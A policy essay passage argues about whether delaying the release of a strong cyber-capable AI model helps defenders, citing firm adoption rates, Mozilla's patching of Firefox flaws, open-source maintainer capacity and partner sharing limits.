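Most firms don't use the AI models already on sale, which weakens the case for releasing new ones early so that firms can learn by using them. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), which relies on the same Census Bureau question throughout. At that pace of half a percentage point a month, another 2% of firms would start using AI during a four-month delay, and it would take nearly five more years for half of all firms to be using it.

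A straight-line projection is probably too pessimistic, since new technologies often spread faster once they become familiar. The figure also counts firms rather than workers, so a corner shop has the same weight as a bank with 200,000 employees, and it may miss staff who use chatbots without telling their managers. Still, the figure suggests that the release date of the newest model has little effect on how much experience most firms have.

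The other 78% of firms may still be prepared for attacks. For most firms, preparation depends on what their suppliers do. A small firm can protect itself fairly well by letting its computers install updates automatically, even if nobody there has used a chatbot.

Experience matters more for dangers that a supplier can't remove, such as a scammer using a cloned voice to ask an accountant for a payment. The accountant has to know that this can happen, and has to call back on a known number. A bank or trade association could teach that in an afternoon with a demonstration, so even here people may not need access to the model.

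### What can be done in a few months

Mozilla could prepare quickly because Mythos identified specific flaws in Firefox, Mozilla owned the code, its engineers knew how to fix it, and they had the model before attackers did. Preparation was slower wherever one of these conditions was missing.

When nobody can name the threat, institutions can only do general work such as keeping backups, and they rarely treat it as urgent until something like Mythos appears. A lack of clear responsibility is harder to overcome. No organisation is responsible for repairing AI's effects on young people's job prospects or voters' beliefs, so an extra three months mostly gives people more time to discuss them. In biology, people may know both the threat and who should respond, but the remedy may not exist yet.

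Even when an open-source project has a maintainer, its flaws may go unfixed if the maintainer has no time. Anthropic knew whom to contact at 680 open-source projects, but most of the flaws it reported to them still had no known patch in November. Paying for maintainers' time could probably have got more flaws fixed than delaying release by another month, although a company can announce a delay without recruiting anyone.

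Early access to the withheld model may be the least essential of the four. Claude Security's customers patched thousands of flaws with a model that anyone could buy, and the banks the ECB wrote to could start replacing old systems without seeing Mythos. Access matters most for flaws that only the strongest model can find. Defenders without access can still make progress if those who have it share what the model found, but for the first month Anthropic's agreements with its partners limited how much the partners could share.
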